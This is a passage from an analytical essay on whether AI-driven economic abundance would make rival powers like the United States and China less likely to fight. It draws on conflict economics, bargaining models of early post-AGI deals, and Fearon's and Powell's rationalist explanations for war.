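This seems to support the idea that people whose families have prospered are more willing to believe everyone can gain. But the questions measured a family's rank, which growth can't raise for everyone.

Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey to test whether economic growth is linked to less zero-sum thinking. The survey has asked people in 72 countries to place themselves between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Among about 91,000 respondents, those who had experienced faster growth in their first twenty years gave answers closer to the second statement, after allowing for age, year of birth and country.

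The effect was small. If growth was five percentage points a year faster throughout someone's childhood, a very large difference, their answer was about 0.019 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chinoy and colleagues also suggest that people can go on thinking in zero-sum terms after their situation has stopped being zero-sum. In the American survey, people gave more zero-sum answers if they, their parents or their grandparents had grown up in a county where slavery had been more common in 1860. A general whose views formed during decades of rivalry might therefore reject a deal that would make both countries rich.

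### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Whether wealth discourages violence also depends on how people get it. Higher wages make leaving a job to fight less attractive, but wealth that armed groups can seize gives them more reason to attack. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) tests for both effects in Colombia's civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries.

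Coffee farming employs many workers, so much of its revenue goes to wages. Oil production employs few, and in Colombia it brought local governments large royalties. Armed groups stole from both the oil industry and those governments. They drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it "the flute", and the mayors of six oil towns let one paramilitary group control more than half of their budgets.

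The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. It compared how violence changed with coffee and oil prices in places that produced more of these goods and places that produced less. To rule out violence driving the coffee price, Dube and Vargas used price changes caused by exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They also used rainfall and temperature to predict where coffee would grow, since farmers' planting decisions might depend on violence.

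The table gives the estimated effects in an average coffee or oil municipality, compared with places that did not produce the commodity.

| | Coffee price falls by about half, 1997–2003 | Oil price almost quadruples, 1998–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural wages | Down by about a third | No clear change |
| Municipal revenue that includes royalties | No clear change | Up 5% |
| Guerrilla attacks | Up 18% | No clear change |
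| Paramilitary attacks | Up 31% | Up 14% |
| Clashes between armed groups | Up 22% | No clear change |
| War casualties | Up 14% | No clear change |

The fall in coffee prices led to about 1,000 additional deaths over seven years. The 2008 version put the increases in violence in coffee areas at only 4% to 8%, so the size of the increases is less certain than their direction.

Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil. Satellite images showed that coca planting did not grow faster in the coffee areas, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that farmers had switched from coffee to coca and brought the drug trade with them.

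Studies of other countries mostly agree. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined the results of 46 natural experiments, which use events outside people's control, such as changes in world prices, to separate cause from effect. Higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. Across all goods, the effects cancelled out on average.

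### Why the total matters less than who earns it

Dube and Vargas explain the pattern with a model by the economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó, in which each worker chooses between a job and raiding. Let *L* be the number of workers, *N* the number who become raiders and *S* the share of all income that the raiders steal. Each job pays a wage *w*, and capital, such as oil wells and machinery, earns *R* in total. People keep switching until both choices pay the same:

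(S ÷ N) × (R + w × (L − N)) = (1 − S) × w

The left side is what each raider steals, and the right side is what a worker keeps after the raids. The equation simplifies to

N ÷ S = L + R ÷ w

Each extra raider steals less than the one before, so N ÷ S gets larger as the number of raiders grows. More people therefore become raiders when capital income rises relative to wages. If both rise a thousandfold, the number of raiders stays the same, because working and raiding become more attractive in the same proportion.

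A shift from wages to capital income can greatly increase raiding. Suppose that quadrupling the number of raiders only doubles what they can steal, and that 1% of workers are raiders when capital earns half as much as the whole workforce could earn in wages. If capital came to earn four times as much as the whole workforce could, about 11% of workers would be raiders.

The model leaves out the chance that a raider dies or goes to prison, which might worry people more as they got richer. It therefore misses the restraint Drexler expects from having more to lose. But it shows that greater total wealth is not enough on its own to make peaceful work more attractive than theft.

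### Would wealth from AI be more like coffee or oil?

AI-made wealth looks more like oil wealth in who would receive it. The automated factories that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would need almost no skilled human labour, so most of the income would go to whoever owned the factories, computer chips and power stations. In a related argument, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares advanced AI to oil in countries whose rulers can neglect their citizens because the state doesn't depend on those citizens' work.

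A government could pay everyone a share of the profits, which would give people more to lose from a war that wrecked the economy. But these payments would not discourage people from joining a militia the way a wage does. A coffee worker who joins gives up the pay from the farm, whereas someone with a guaranteed income could join and still collect it.

Wages would also matter less if machines did the fighting. Using a robot in a war would still mean giving up what the robot could have produced, but no recruit would have to be persuaded to leave a good job. The mechanism behind the coffee result could then almost disappear, even in a country where everyone was rich.

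Gartzke's explanation for peace between rich neighbours depends on conquest bringing little profit, partly because skilled people can flee or refuse to work. An AI workforce might be easier to capture, because an invader could seize it by taking a data centre and a working copy of the AI.

The owner of a data centre could try to wipe its computers before an invader captured them. Even an intact data centre would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and the suppliers might refuse to deal with the invader. An oil field is less fragile, since the oil stays in the ground whoever owns it. Thieves could also copy an AI system without any invasion, but the original owner could still use it.

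In the two-actor example, A raises its holding from 500 units to 900 by taking 400 from B, and the break-even risk is 8%. If three-quarters of what A seizes were destroyed or stopped working, A would end up with only 600 units, and the break-even risk would fall to less than 3%. With 50% growth, the same losses would cut the break-even risk from 59% to 31%. Making wealth hard to seize therefore strengthens the case for settling, both when growth is large and when it is small.

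If AI can quickly build factories anywhere, an expanding economy could be short mainly of land, minerals and sunlight, which would remain easier to seize than a working computer industry. Territory might then become more valuable to a conqueror again, reversing Gartzke's mechanism.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that growth from AI could ease tensions between states, and that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. But they also expect this growth to make states afraid of being overtaken. They point out that writers on international relations since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it causes, as a cause of war. Growth that made both the United States and China richer could still frighten one of them if the other was growing much faster.

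The Colombian results don't bear directly on that fear. The guerrillas and paramilitaries recruited rural workers, and local economic conditions affected how easily they could do so. A government deciding whether to attack another major power would already have a standing army, and the wages its leaders could earn in other work would probably not affect their decision.

### From slow growth to a sudden prospect

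The growth in these studies was also far slower than the growth Drexler has in mind. At the 3.5% a year he uses for comparison, an economy roughly doubles in twenty years. The self-reproducing factories MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could multiply output more than two hundredfold in the same time.

Extending the results to the factories' growth rate of about 32% a year would be little more than a guess. If the relationship that Chinoy and colleagues found held at that rate, people who grew up during the expansion would give answers roughly 0.11 less zero-sum than people who grew up with 2% growth. The change would be noticeable, but it would come twenty years after the expansion began, and the people making the first decisions about AI would have grown up before the expansion.

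Sudden growth could also feel very different from slow growth. Many people might lose their jobs and fall behind the owners of AI, even while becoming richer themselves. Chinoy and colleagues found no clear sign that falling down the income ranking makes people think in more zero-sum terms, which is mildly reassuring. But the declines in their data mostly happened over a generation or more, and people might react less calmly if their whole profession lost its position within a few years.

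A more basic difference is that Drexler wants the prospect of wealth to restrain people before the wealth arrives, while Friedman, Inglehart, and Chinoy and colleagues all studied people who had already lived with growth or security. In their explanations, people feel less envious after years of doing better, or take safety for granted after a secure childhood, and a forecast of wealth, however large, doesn't give them either experience.

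Drexler's own mechanism doesn't need people to become more tolerant first, because a government with no sympathy for its rival could still decide that a fight would put too much at risk. The coffee result is some evidence that people respond to this kind of risk, since rural Colombians had more to lose by fighting when farm work paid well. But those wages were already available, while Drexler's governments would have to give up a chance of victory for an economy that nobody has yet seen.

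## Should rivals wait, or divide the future before anyone knows who will win?

A government is more likely to give up a chance of victory if it gets something definite in return. Whether it can get that depends on what the two sides postpone. They could put off:

- the fight, in which one side tries to impose its will on the other
- the choice of values, or what people should do with the new wealth
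- the division of resources, or how much of the new wealth each side gets

Drexler's argument is about whether rivals should fight, and it fits well with putting off the choice of values, because two sides with secure shares can take as long as they like to decide what to do with them. Delaying the division itself is more dangerous. If A and B agree to settle their shares later, each has to worry that the other will be far stronger by then and take nearly everything, which gives both a reason to race now.

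Rivals who want to postpone a fight may have to agree on how to divide the future before anyone knows who will win. Two friends who each buy a raffle ticket can agree before the draw to share the prize, and decide afterwards what to spend it on. Once the draw is over, the winner has little reason to agree to share.

### The case for waiting

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill argues that society should aim for a state from which it can reach many good futures, without choosing a final destination yet. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education will keep options open. Philosophers and novelists since Plato have described ideal societies that now look dystopian, and MacAskill expects people today to make mistakes that their descendants will find just as obvious. He and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable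 period, safe from catastrophe, in which people would debate what a good future is.

The argument from abundance mainly supports postponing the choice of values. MacAskill lists material abundance and the ability to avoid war among the things a society would want whatever its final aims, so rivals could pursue both while they still disagree about values.

MacAskill applies similar reasoning to resources in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), where he suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country to build industry in space could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Any division of other stars could also last for an extremely long time. He suggests rules that would take effect only later, for instance once the space economy reached 1% the size of Earth's.

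A ban on taking space resources is itself an early agreement, though, and it postpones the division without making it safer. If the ban ended before the parties had agreed on shares, the strongest country at the time could take most of what the ban had protected.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee that people will agree about values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, and AI advisers could help people with different starting assumptions do much more of it. If reflection doesn't lead rivals to agree, they will still need to divide the resources, and waiting will only have changed who has the advantage.

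### Two powers and 10,000 units

Insurance shows why some deals have to come early. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Fin Moorhouse applies this to rival powers in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*

In his example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will be left with 1. Both have logarithmic utility. In base 10, each tenfold increase in resources adds 1 to utility, so 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. If the United States wins with probability *p*, the expected utility of racing is 4*p* for the United States and 4(1 − *p*) for China.

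At even odds, racing is worth 2 to each side, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because the logarithm of 100 is 2. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Both sides would gain from any division that gave each more than 100 units, so the American share could be anything between 1% and 99%.

The range narrows when one side is ahead. Having 5,000 units is worth about 3.7, so the United States prefers an even split to racing only if 4p is less than 3.7, where p is its chance of winning. That means a chance below about 92%. The same limit applies to China, so both sides would accept an even split only if the American chance is between about 8% and 92%. Beyond those limits, some deal would still suit both, but it would have to favour the stronger side.

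Growth widens the range of odds at which both rivals would accept an even split. If the total stayed at today's 20 units and the loser still fell back to 1, both would accept only if each had between about a 23% and a 77% chance of winning. The prospect of abundance therefore makes an even split attractive to a favourite that would otherwise refuse it. But this depends on logarithmic utility, since a power that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from an even split at even odds.

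### What happens if there is no deal?

In Moorhouse's example, the sides race if they don't reach an agreement, so each side's disagreement point is what it expects to get from the race. The 10 units each side has today therefore don't affect which deals it would accept.

This can lead to deals that Drexler would not call paretotopian. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, China would prefer a guaranteed 3 units to racing, even though it has 10 units now. Such a deal would be a Pareto improvement on the race but would leave China much poorer than it is today. Even a thousandfold expansion doesn't guarantee that both sides will end up better off than they are now if one has to bargain from a very weak position.

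The disagreement point also changes as the sides learn more about who is likely to win. The table shows the smallest certain amount each side would accept instead of racing. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides receive their minimum.

| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
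| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As a formula, the surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

The surplus is largest at even odds and shrinks faster and faster as one side pulls ahead. Moorhouse uses this to show that rivals should expect it to fall over time, whatever the odds are now.

Suppose both sides think the United States has an 80% chance of winning. They can't reasonably expect that estimate to rise, or they would already have raised it. If news can only move it to 95% or 65%, the two must be equally likely. A move to 95% would reduce the surplus by about 4,700 units, while a move to 65% would add only about 1,200. On average, waiting for the news makes the surplus smaller.

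### How much does delay cost?

The surplus measures how much better a deal is than racing. If the two sides are sure to make a deal eventually, a smaller surplus matters less than it might seem, because they will still have 10,000 units to divide.

For example, suppose the odds are even today, but both sides will soon learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. They could agree on 5,000 units each now. If they wait and then split the surplus equally, the stronger side will get about 7,000 and the weaker about 3,000. Under logarithmic utility, an even chance of getting either amount is worth about as much as a guaranteed 4,600 units, so waiting leaves each side about 8% worse off than agreeing now. If they never made a deal, each would face a gamble worth only 100 units, so the main danger in waiting is that the stronger side will stop negotiating.

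The side that is ahead may still want to wait. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, splitting the surplus equally now would give it about 5,800 units and China about 4,200. If they waited until that chance had moved to either 95% or 65% and then split the surplus the same way, the prospect would be worth about 6,500 units to the United States but only 3,000 to China.

Moorhouse answers that the weaker side can offer the stronger one a larger share to sign early. China could offer the United States 6,600 units and keep 3,400, and both would be better off than if they waited. This works if they agree about the odds. An American government convinced its lead would keep growing might turn down the 6,600, and China might be too proud to offer it.

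Moorhouse also thinks early deals are likely to be fairer. He compares them to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before they know their position in it. If neither power knows who will win, both have a reason to protect the loser. Once they know, the terms will mostly reflect who is stronger.

### Bets on growth and on morality

Rivals could also make deals that depend on how large the total turns out to be. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob each expect to have either 100 units or 10, depending on whether the economy takes off. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob has logarithmic utility and is more worried about ending up with 10. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the economy takes off, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it doesn't. The deal raises Annie's average holding from 55 units to 66. Bob also benefits,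 because his prospects were worth the same to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units and are now worth 35.5.

Dividing the future before anyone knows who will win could give a cautious government enough whatever happens, and an ambitious one more if growth turns out to be enormous. Neither would need to think it was more likely than the other to win the race.

Moorhouse's most unusual proposal is a bet on which moral view is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that further reflection will support a view on which resources can do a hundred times as much good as they otherwise would. Ava wants to do as much good as possible, so she cares far more about having resources if that view is correct. Ben cares equally about having them either way. Each expects to have 50 units of resources. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his if the view turns out to be correct, and Ava promises Ben 6 of hers if it doesn't. By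 Ava's measure, her prospects nearly double, from 545 to about 1,040. Ben's improve slightly, from 50 to 50.4.

Two equally rich powers can't gain much more than this, because Ava can at most double her holding by taking everything Ben has. In a large market, she could buy from many people and multiply her holding in the case she cares about by up to ten, because that case has a one in ten chance of happening.

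Rivals who bet on the outcome need a way to judge who has won. Moorhouse suggests that they could agree in advance on an AI model, what to ask it and on what date. The bet would let them postpone choosing between values while agreeing now on what should follow from the choice. But people who hold a value sacred would probably refuse to bet on it, and a government might not accept an AI's answer about the beliefs that justify its rule.

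### Why people may settle for less before they are rich

*Convergence and Compromise* gives another reason why the timing of a bargain matters. Some people have mixed preferences: they have wants that can be fully satisfied and a weaker wish for something without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these people might get most of what they want from a small share if they bargain while still poor. Once they are rich, their satiable wants are already met, so only the unlimited wish is left to bargain over.

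In the two-actor example, suppose B values every unit equally, while A has the mixed values described earlier and values x units at x ÷ (x + 1) + 0.001x. Each has half a unit now and would keep it if they failed to agree. If they divide a future total of 1,000 units by Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of their gains, A gets about 180 units and B about 820. A accepts the smaller share because the first few dozen units matter so much to it.

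Now suppose A and B each already have 500 units when they bargain over another 1,000. A's modest wants are almost fully satisfied, so A now cares about extra units the same way B does. Nash's rule therefore gives them 500 each, and B would have to give up far more to reach an agreement.

With early bargaining, it therefore takes fewer resources to satisfy people with mixed preferences, which leaves more for those whose wants have no limit. But A may regret the deal. Once rich, A could conclude that it had traded away most of the future because it was poor and had not thought about what else it might want.

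### Selling too soon

Moorhouse thinks the main objection to early deals is that people might make them unwisely. They might be impatient, or fail to imagine what great wealth could do, and later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. If AI had replaced most human work by then, they couldn't earn back what they had sold. This differs from simply regretting a lost bet, which may have been reasonable when it was made.

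Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. Wealth became extremely concentrated in a small group of insiders.

Moorhouse fears that a market in claims on the future could go the same way, because rich and well-connected people would be the first to understand what the claims were worth. The great powers are less likely to be cheated like this, since they have expert advisers and don't need to sell their claims to buy food. But the people who signed a treaty between these powers would be deciding for everyone else, including people not yet born, and might understand AI much less well than the companies building it.

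The objection is strongest against deals that permanently give up resources in exchange for something now, and weaker against an even split between two powers that could otherwise lose everything. A government that later regretted settling for 5,000 units would still have 500 times what it started with.

### Tests, exits and caps

Moorhouse considers several ways to limit the damage from bad early deals. One is to let people sign them only after passing a test of understanding, though society would have to agree on how hard to make the test. People already disagree about how much understanding to require for decisions such as euthanasia and some elective surgery.

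A deal could also include a rule for cancelling it. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress. Moorhouse would go further and let the parties name a future AI model that could void the deal if it judged that one of them had made a serious mistake. Mistakes would be hard to tell from bad luck, because whoever does badly out of a deal will want to call it a mistake. Between rival powers, a broad rule could defeat the deal's purpose, since a state that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to argue that it should never have agreed to an even split.

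A cap on how much people can stake seems more robust. Moorhouse suggests a limit of, say, 10% of each person's eventual claim on future resources, so that even a terrible decision would leave them with most of it.

Rival powers could do something similar, and judging by these figures, even a small guarantee would probably be worth a lot. Suppose the United States and China agreed to take 500 of the 10,000 units each and leave the other 9,000 to the winner. At even odds, the value of each side's prospects would rise from the equivalent of a guaranteed 100 units to about 2,180. The winner would end up with nineteen times as much as the loser, rather than ten thousand times as much without a deal. Losing would be much less frightening, but the two would still race for the 9,000 units, with whatever danger of war or accidents that involved.

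### Agreements that expire

Rivals who are unsure what they are giving up could make a temporary agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible. He suggests that a first deal about the future could cover only the resources people are likely to use within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period.

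MacAskill would have all major new laws and institutions expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a 19-year limit for every law and constitution, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests that if AI made events move much faster, the limit could be measured in computation instead of years.

The best precedent for a temporary institution may be Intelsat, an international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its partners set up Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first. To get favourable terms quickly, it promised to renegotiate them later, expecting to do less well then. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973,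 capped its share of the votes at 40%, however much it used the system.

Intelsat shows that a leading power will sometimes sign a temporary deal and then accept a smaller role. But its founders were mostly American allies, and the Soviet Union, the main American rival, launched its own system in 1971. A country with more votes in Intelsat also could not use them to take over the other members, so nobody had to fear that the renegotiation would come too late.

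MacAskill drafted a similar treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A group of countries would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The treaty would be interim, and its members would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

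### The race before the renewal

An expiry date could bring back the problem the deal was meant to solve. If one side has become much stronger by the time the two renegotiate, the new terms will reflect its strength. On Moorhouse's figures, a side whose chance of winning had fallen to 1% would get only about 440 of the 10,000 units, even if the two still split the surplus equally. Both sides can foresee this, so both have a reason to race for a strong position before the deal expires. Moorhouse warns that the original deal might then collapse early.

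The deadline in MacAskill's draft treaty could have this problem. Five years after AGI arrives, the members may know who would win a contest, and the uncertainty that made them willing to share would be gone. Frequent renewals would also split decisions about the future into a series of small ones, which Drexler's argument has to avoid.

A longer agreement would postpone the race, and limits on how fast each side could grow during it would make racing less tempting. Another solution is to make only some parts of the agreement permanent. Two powers could permanently guarantee each other a minimum share and revisit everything else as they learned more. Moorhouse notes that early deals could cover only who owns resources, not what the owners do with them. Rivals could then divide resources without settling which values to pursue.

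Moorhouse also posted his argument on an online forum, as finm (2026), under the title *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* Some readers there preferred other kinds of deal. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why the parties should fix the terms at all, when they could agree on general principles and trust wiser successors to apply them fairly. That would avoid many early mistakes, but a power that expected to be weaker might not want to rely on its rival's successors to be fair.

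The commenter OscarD worried that two separate powers spreading through space could still threaten or fight each other. He suggested that the United States and China build one superintelligent AI together and give each country some influence over its decisions. They might even agree on how the AI should reflect on morality, since each country presumably believes that a fair process would support its own views. The two countries would then share control of the AI instead of dividing resources, and both would have to trust a single system with everything.

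Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. A pause could also give them more time to reach a bargain. As long as neither side gained ground, the odds would stay uncertain and an even split would remain attractive to both. But if they used the pause only to prepare for the next race, one of them might end it too far ahead to want a deal.

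## Why might rivals fight even when a better deal exists?

Two powers that would both gain from sharing the future might still race for all of it or go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because war destroys lives and property, some peaceful division must leave both sides better off than fighting would. He then explains why they might fail to agree on one beforehand.

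Suppose A and B dispute 100 units. A war would destroy 20, the winner would take the other 80, and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40 units to each on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. If A had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 64 units to A and 16 to B, and both would prefer any division that gave A between 64 and 84. The range of deals that both prefer to war shifts with the odds, but it is always 20 units wide, the amount war would destroy.

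Abundance widens the range of deals that both rivals prefer to war if fighting would prevent the expansion. If A and B expect the total to grow to 100,000 units, but a war at even odds would leave the winner with only 80, each would accept any share above 40 units.

Fearon gave three reasons why two sides that understand a better deal exists may still fight. Each may know something the other doesn't, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, or they may be unable to divide the thing they are fighting over.

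### Bluffing about strength

Suppose B doesn't know whether A's chance of winning is 50% or 80%. A could tell B, but a weak A would gain by claiming to be strong, so B has little reason to believe what A says.

If B can make only one offer, it must choose between a high one and a low one. Offering 64 of the 100 units would satisfy even a strong A and leave B with 36. Offering 40 would leave B with 60 if A is weak, but a strong A would refuse and fight a war worth 16 to B. On average, B does better with the low offer if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below about 55%. War can therefore result from a reasonable gamble, even though B and a strong A would both have preferred a 64–36 split.

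A larger shared gain gives B less reason to risk the low offer if war would forfeit that gain. With 100,000 units at stake, the low offer still saves B only 24 units but now risks nearly 100,000, so B should make it only if the chance that A is strong is below about 1 in 4,000. If war would instead destroy a fifth of the total, whatever its size, growth would leave the 55% threshold unchanged.

Advanced AI could make this kind of mistake more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two states may disagree about which is stronger. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems. A state would also find it hard to prove its strength, since revealing a secret way into a rival's networks would let the rival close it.

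### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some stakes seem impossible to split, such as a holy site or first place in a ranking. Fearon doubted that such stakes explain many wars, because the side that gives way can usually receive something else in return. Such compensation may fail when people consider the stake sacred, as it did with many of the Israelis and Palestinians in the experiments on peace deals.

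The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two sides with equal chances in a war could toss a coin for the prize instead. Each would be as likely to get it as by fighting, and neither would suffer the losses of a war. But the loser of the toss could still start the war, so the obstacle is that neither side can commit to accepting the result.

A decisive strategic advantage can't be divided between rivals, because two powers can't both impose their will on each other. If they drew lots for it, the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement before the winner's AI was ready. They could agree that neither will have it, but each would have to trust the other not to pursue it in secret.

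### A promise that the winner can break

Powell thought that large, rapid shifts in power create the most important commitment problems. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but B is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. B may sincerely promise A half of everything, but nothing will hold B to that promise once B can take it all. If A expects B to break it, A may do better to fight while the odds are still even.

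B could try to compensate A in advance. By Powell's reasoning, A will wait only if what B can give it now, plus what A could still secure later, is worth at least as much to A as fighting now. Suppose the world produces 100 units this decade and 100 in the next, and a war would destroy a fifth of both. Fighting now is worth 80 units to A. B can give A all 100 of this decade's units, so A has a reason to wait even if it will get nothing later.

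Now suppose the world will produce 100,000 units in the next decade. Fighting now is worth about 40,000 to A, and B can still offer only 100. Abundance makes the commitment problem much worse in this case, because nearly all the wealth arrives after the shift in power.

Even a partial shift can cause a war. If A has a 50% chance of winning now and expects to split the benefits of avoiding a later war equally with B, it can accept a fall in that chance to about 37%. If it expects a bigger fall, it does better to fight at once.

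The result changes if a war would prevent the expansion. Fighting is then worth only 80 units to A again, so B can offer A enough to keep the peace. A nuclear war might well prevent the expansion, but a cyberattack on a few data centres might only delay B's project, and A could still enjoy the expansion later.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect this kind of attack if the United States races to build superintelligence. China or Russia might fear that the finished system could disable their nuclear weapons. A limited cyber or conventional attack before the system was ready could seem less dangerous than waiting, because the United States might not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: rivals are unaware of what is at stake, the project stays secret, or rivals believe they can still win. Secrecy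 seems unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres, and American supporters of a race have openly said they want military superiority.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and China and the United States would both hesitate to strike a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take a similar risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Governments could therefore conclude from the same evidence that abundance was coming and that they had to act before a rival took control of it.

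### Why a rich neighbour can be frightening

States can also come into conflict when neither wants anything the other has, because steps that make one state safer make others less safe. This is called the security dilemma. If state A builds missiles to protect itself, state B can't be sure that A will use them only for defence, so B builds missiles too, and A feels less safe than before.

Wealth can have the same effect, because a state can use its factories to make weapons. Suppose a thousandfold expansion leaves A with 900 units and B with 100, and that 100 may be enough to give B's people everything they want. If A spent 12% of its wealth on weapons, B couldn't match that even by spending everything it had. B therefore has a reason to want a larger share even if it has no other use for one. Satiable values don't solve this problem, because the amount B needs to be safe depends on how much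 A has.

The danger is greater when striking first is an advantage. In the original dispute over 100 units, suppose that whichever side attacks first has a 70% chance of winning the 80 units left after fighting. Attacking first is then worth 56 units to each side. No division of 100 units can give both sides 56, so at least one will be tempted to attack. If the attacker's chance were only 60%, attacking first would be worth 48 units, and both sides would do better with an even split.

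### Making an attack pointless

One of Drexler's remedies for the security dilemma is structured transparency, which means revealing some facts to a rival while keeping others secret. A 2024 essay in the series *AI Prospects* discusses the idea, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools for it, such as software that removes sensitive details from records, limits on what inspectors can ask and how often, and access that requires several parties' permission. AI could search the data for signs of a coming attack, under agreed rules about what it may report. For example, a monitoring system might confirm that a data centre wasn't training a forbidden model, without revealing what the data centre was doing instead.

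This could ease a problem that political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see as the main reason arms control is rare. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also reveal secrets that would help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman draw on related research to argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't part of everyday economic and military life.

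General-purpose AI fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because satellites could detect its data centres and a state could keep them separate from the computers that run its military AI. They admit that control would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power. Drexler's point about increasingly efficient algorithms suggests that inspectors couldn't rely for long on counting large data centres.

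Drexler also wants states to use AI to design and build defensive systems so quickly and in such numbers that attacking becomes pointless. In the example above, cutting the attacker's chance of winning from 70% to 60% would be enough. He argues this would be safer than nuclear deterrence, which has kept the peace between the great powers but could fail catastrophically.

But a defence can also help an attacker. A state with a perfect missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited such shields to keep both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation. Both sides would therefore have to build Drexler's defences at about the same pace, and each would have to be able to check the other's. AI also may not favour defence. Rendall and colleagues report concerns that it could help attackers invent biological weapons or find nuclear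 submarines, though Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

Rivals also have to recognize that these options exist. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler proposes using strategic pressure to overcome the obstacles to a mutually beneficial deal, rather than to force concessions. He relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threatening a rival with punishment and warning it about the natural consequences of its actions. For instance, a government might warn its rival that if both keep racing, neither will be able to rule out a surprise attack.

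Drexler thinks that even a military build-up could support this kind of diplomacy. Planners could also work out the details of cooperation without waiting for their leaders to endorse it. The planning seems sensible and takes little effort. The build-up is riskier because a rival would see the same new weapons whether they were meant to back a warning or prepare an attack. Such pressure would probably work only after the two sides had some way to check each other's intentions.

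### What could hold both sides to a deal?

No court can make the United States or China keep an agreement, and a state about to dominate the world would hardly care about damage to its reputation. In the Forethought paper on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse considers several other ways to enforce a division of future resources.

One approach is for both sides to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead for a single betrayal to be decisive. Each would watch the other and respond to small violations with small penalties. This addresses Powell's problem because the balance of power doesn't shift. It works only if each side can see what the other is doing and cares enough about the future to give up a quick gain. Moorhouse worries that a state could secretly collect the technology it needed to break away, and that it would then be too late to punish it. Some writers would add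 a threat to sabotage any project that got too far ahead, which could slow a race but might also start a war.

Advanced AI might also let a state bind itself. It could hand some decisions to AI systems that would punish a rival for breaking a deal, even after punishment had stopped being useful. The Soviet Union built a crude version, "Dead Hand", to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Moorhouse suggests that AI could respond in proportion to the offence. A state could even give an AI system the power to damage that state if the state broke the deal.

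In the earlier example, this would let B credibly promise to share 100,000 units equally. Breaking the promise would double B's holding, so the system would have to be able to destroy at least half of what B then owned. That fraction is the same at any level of growth.

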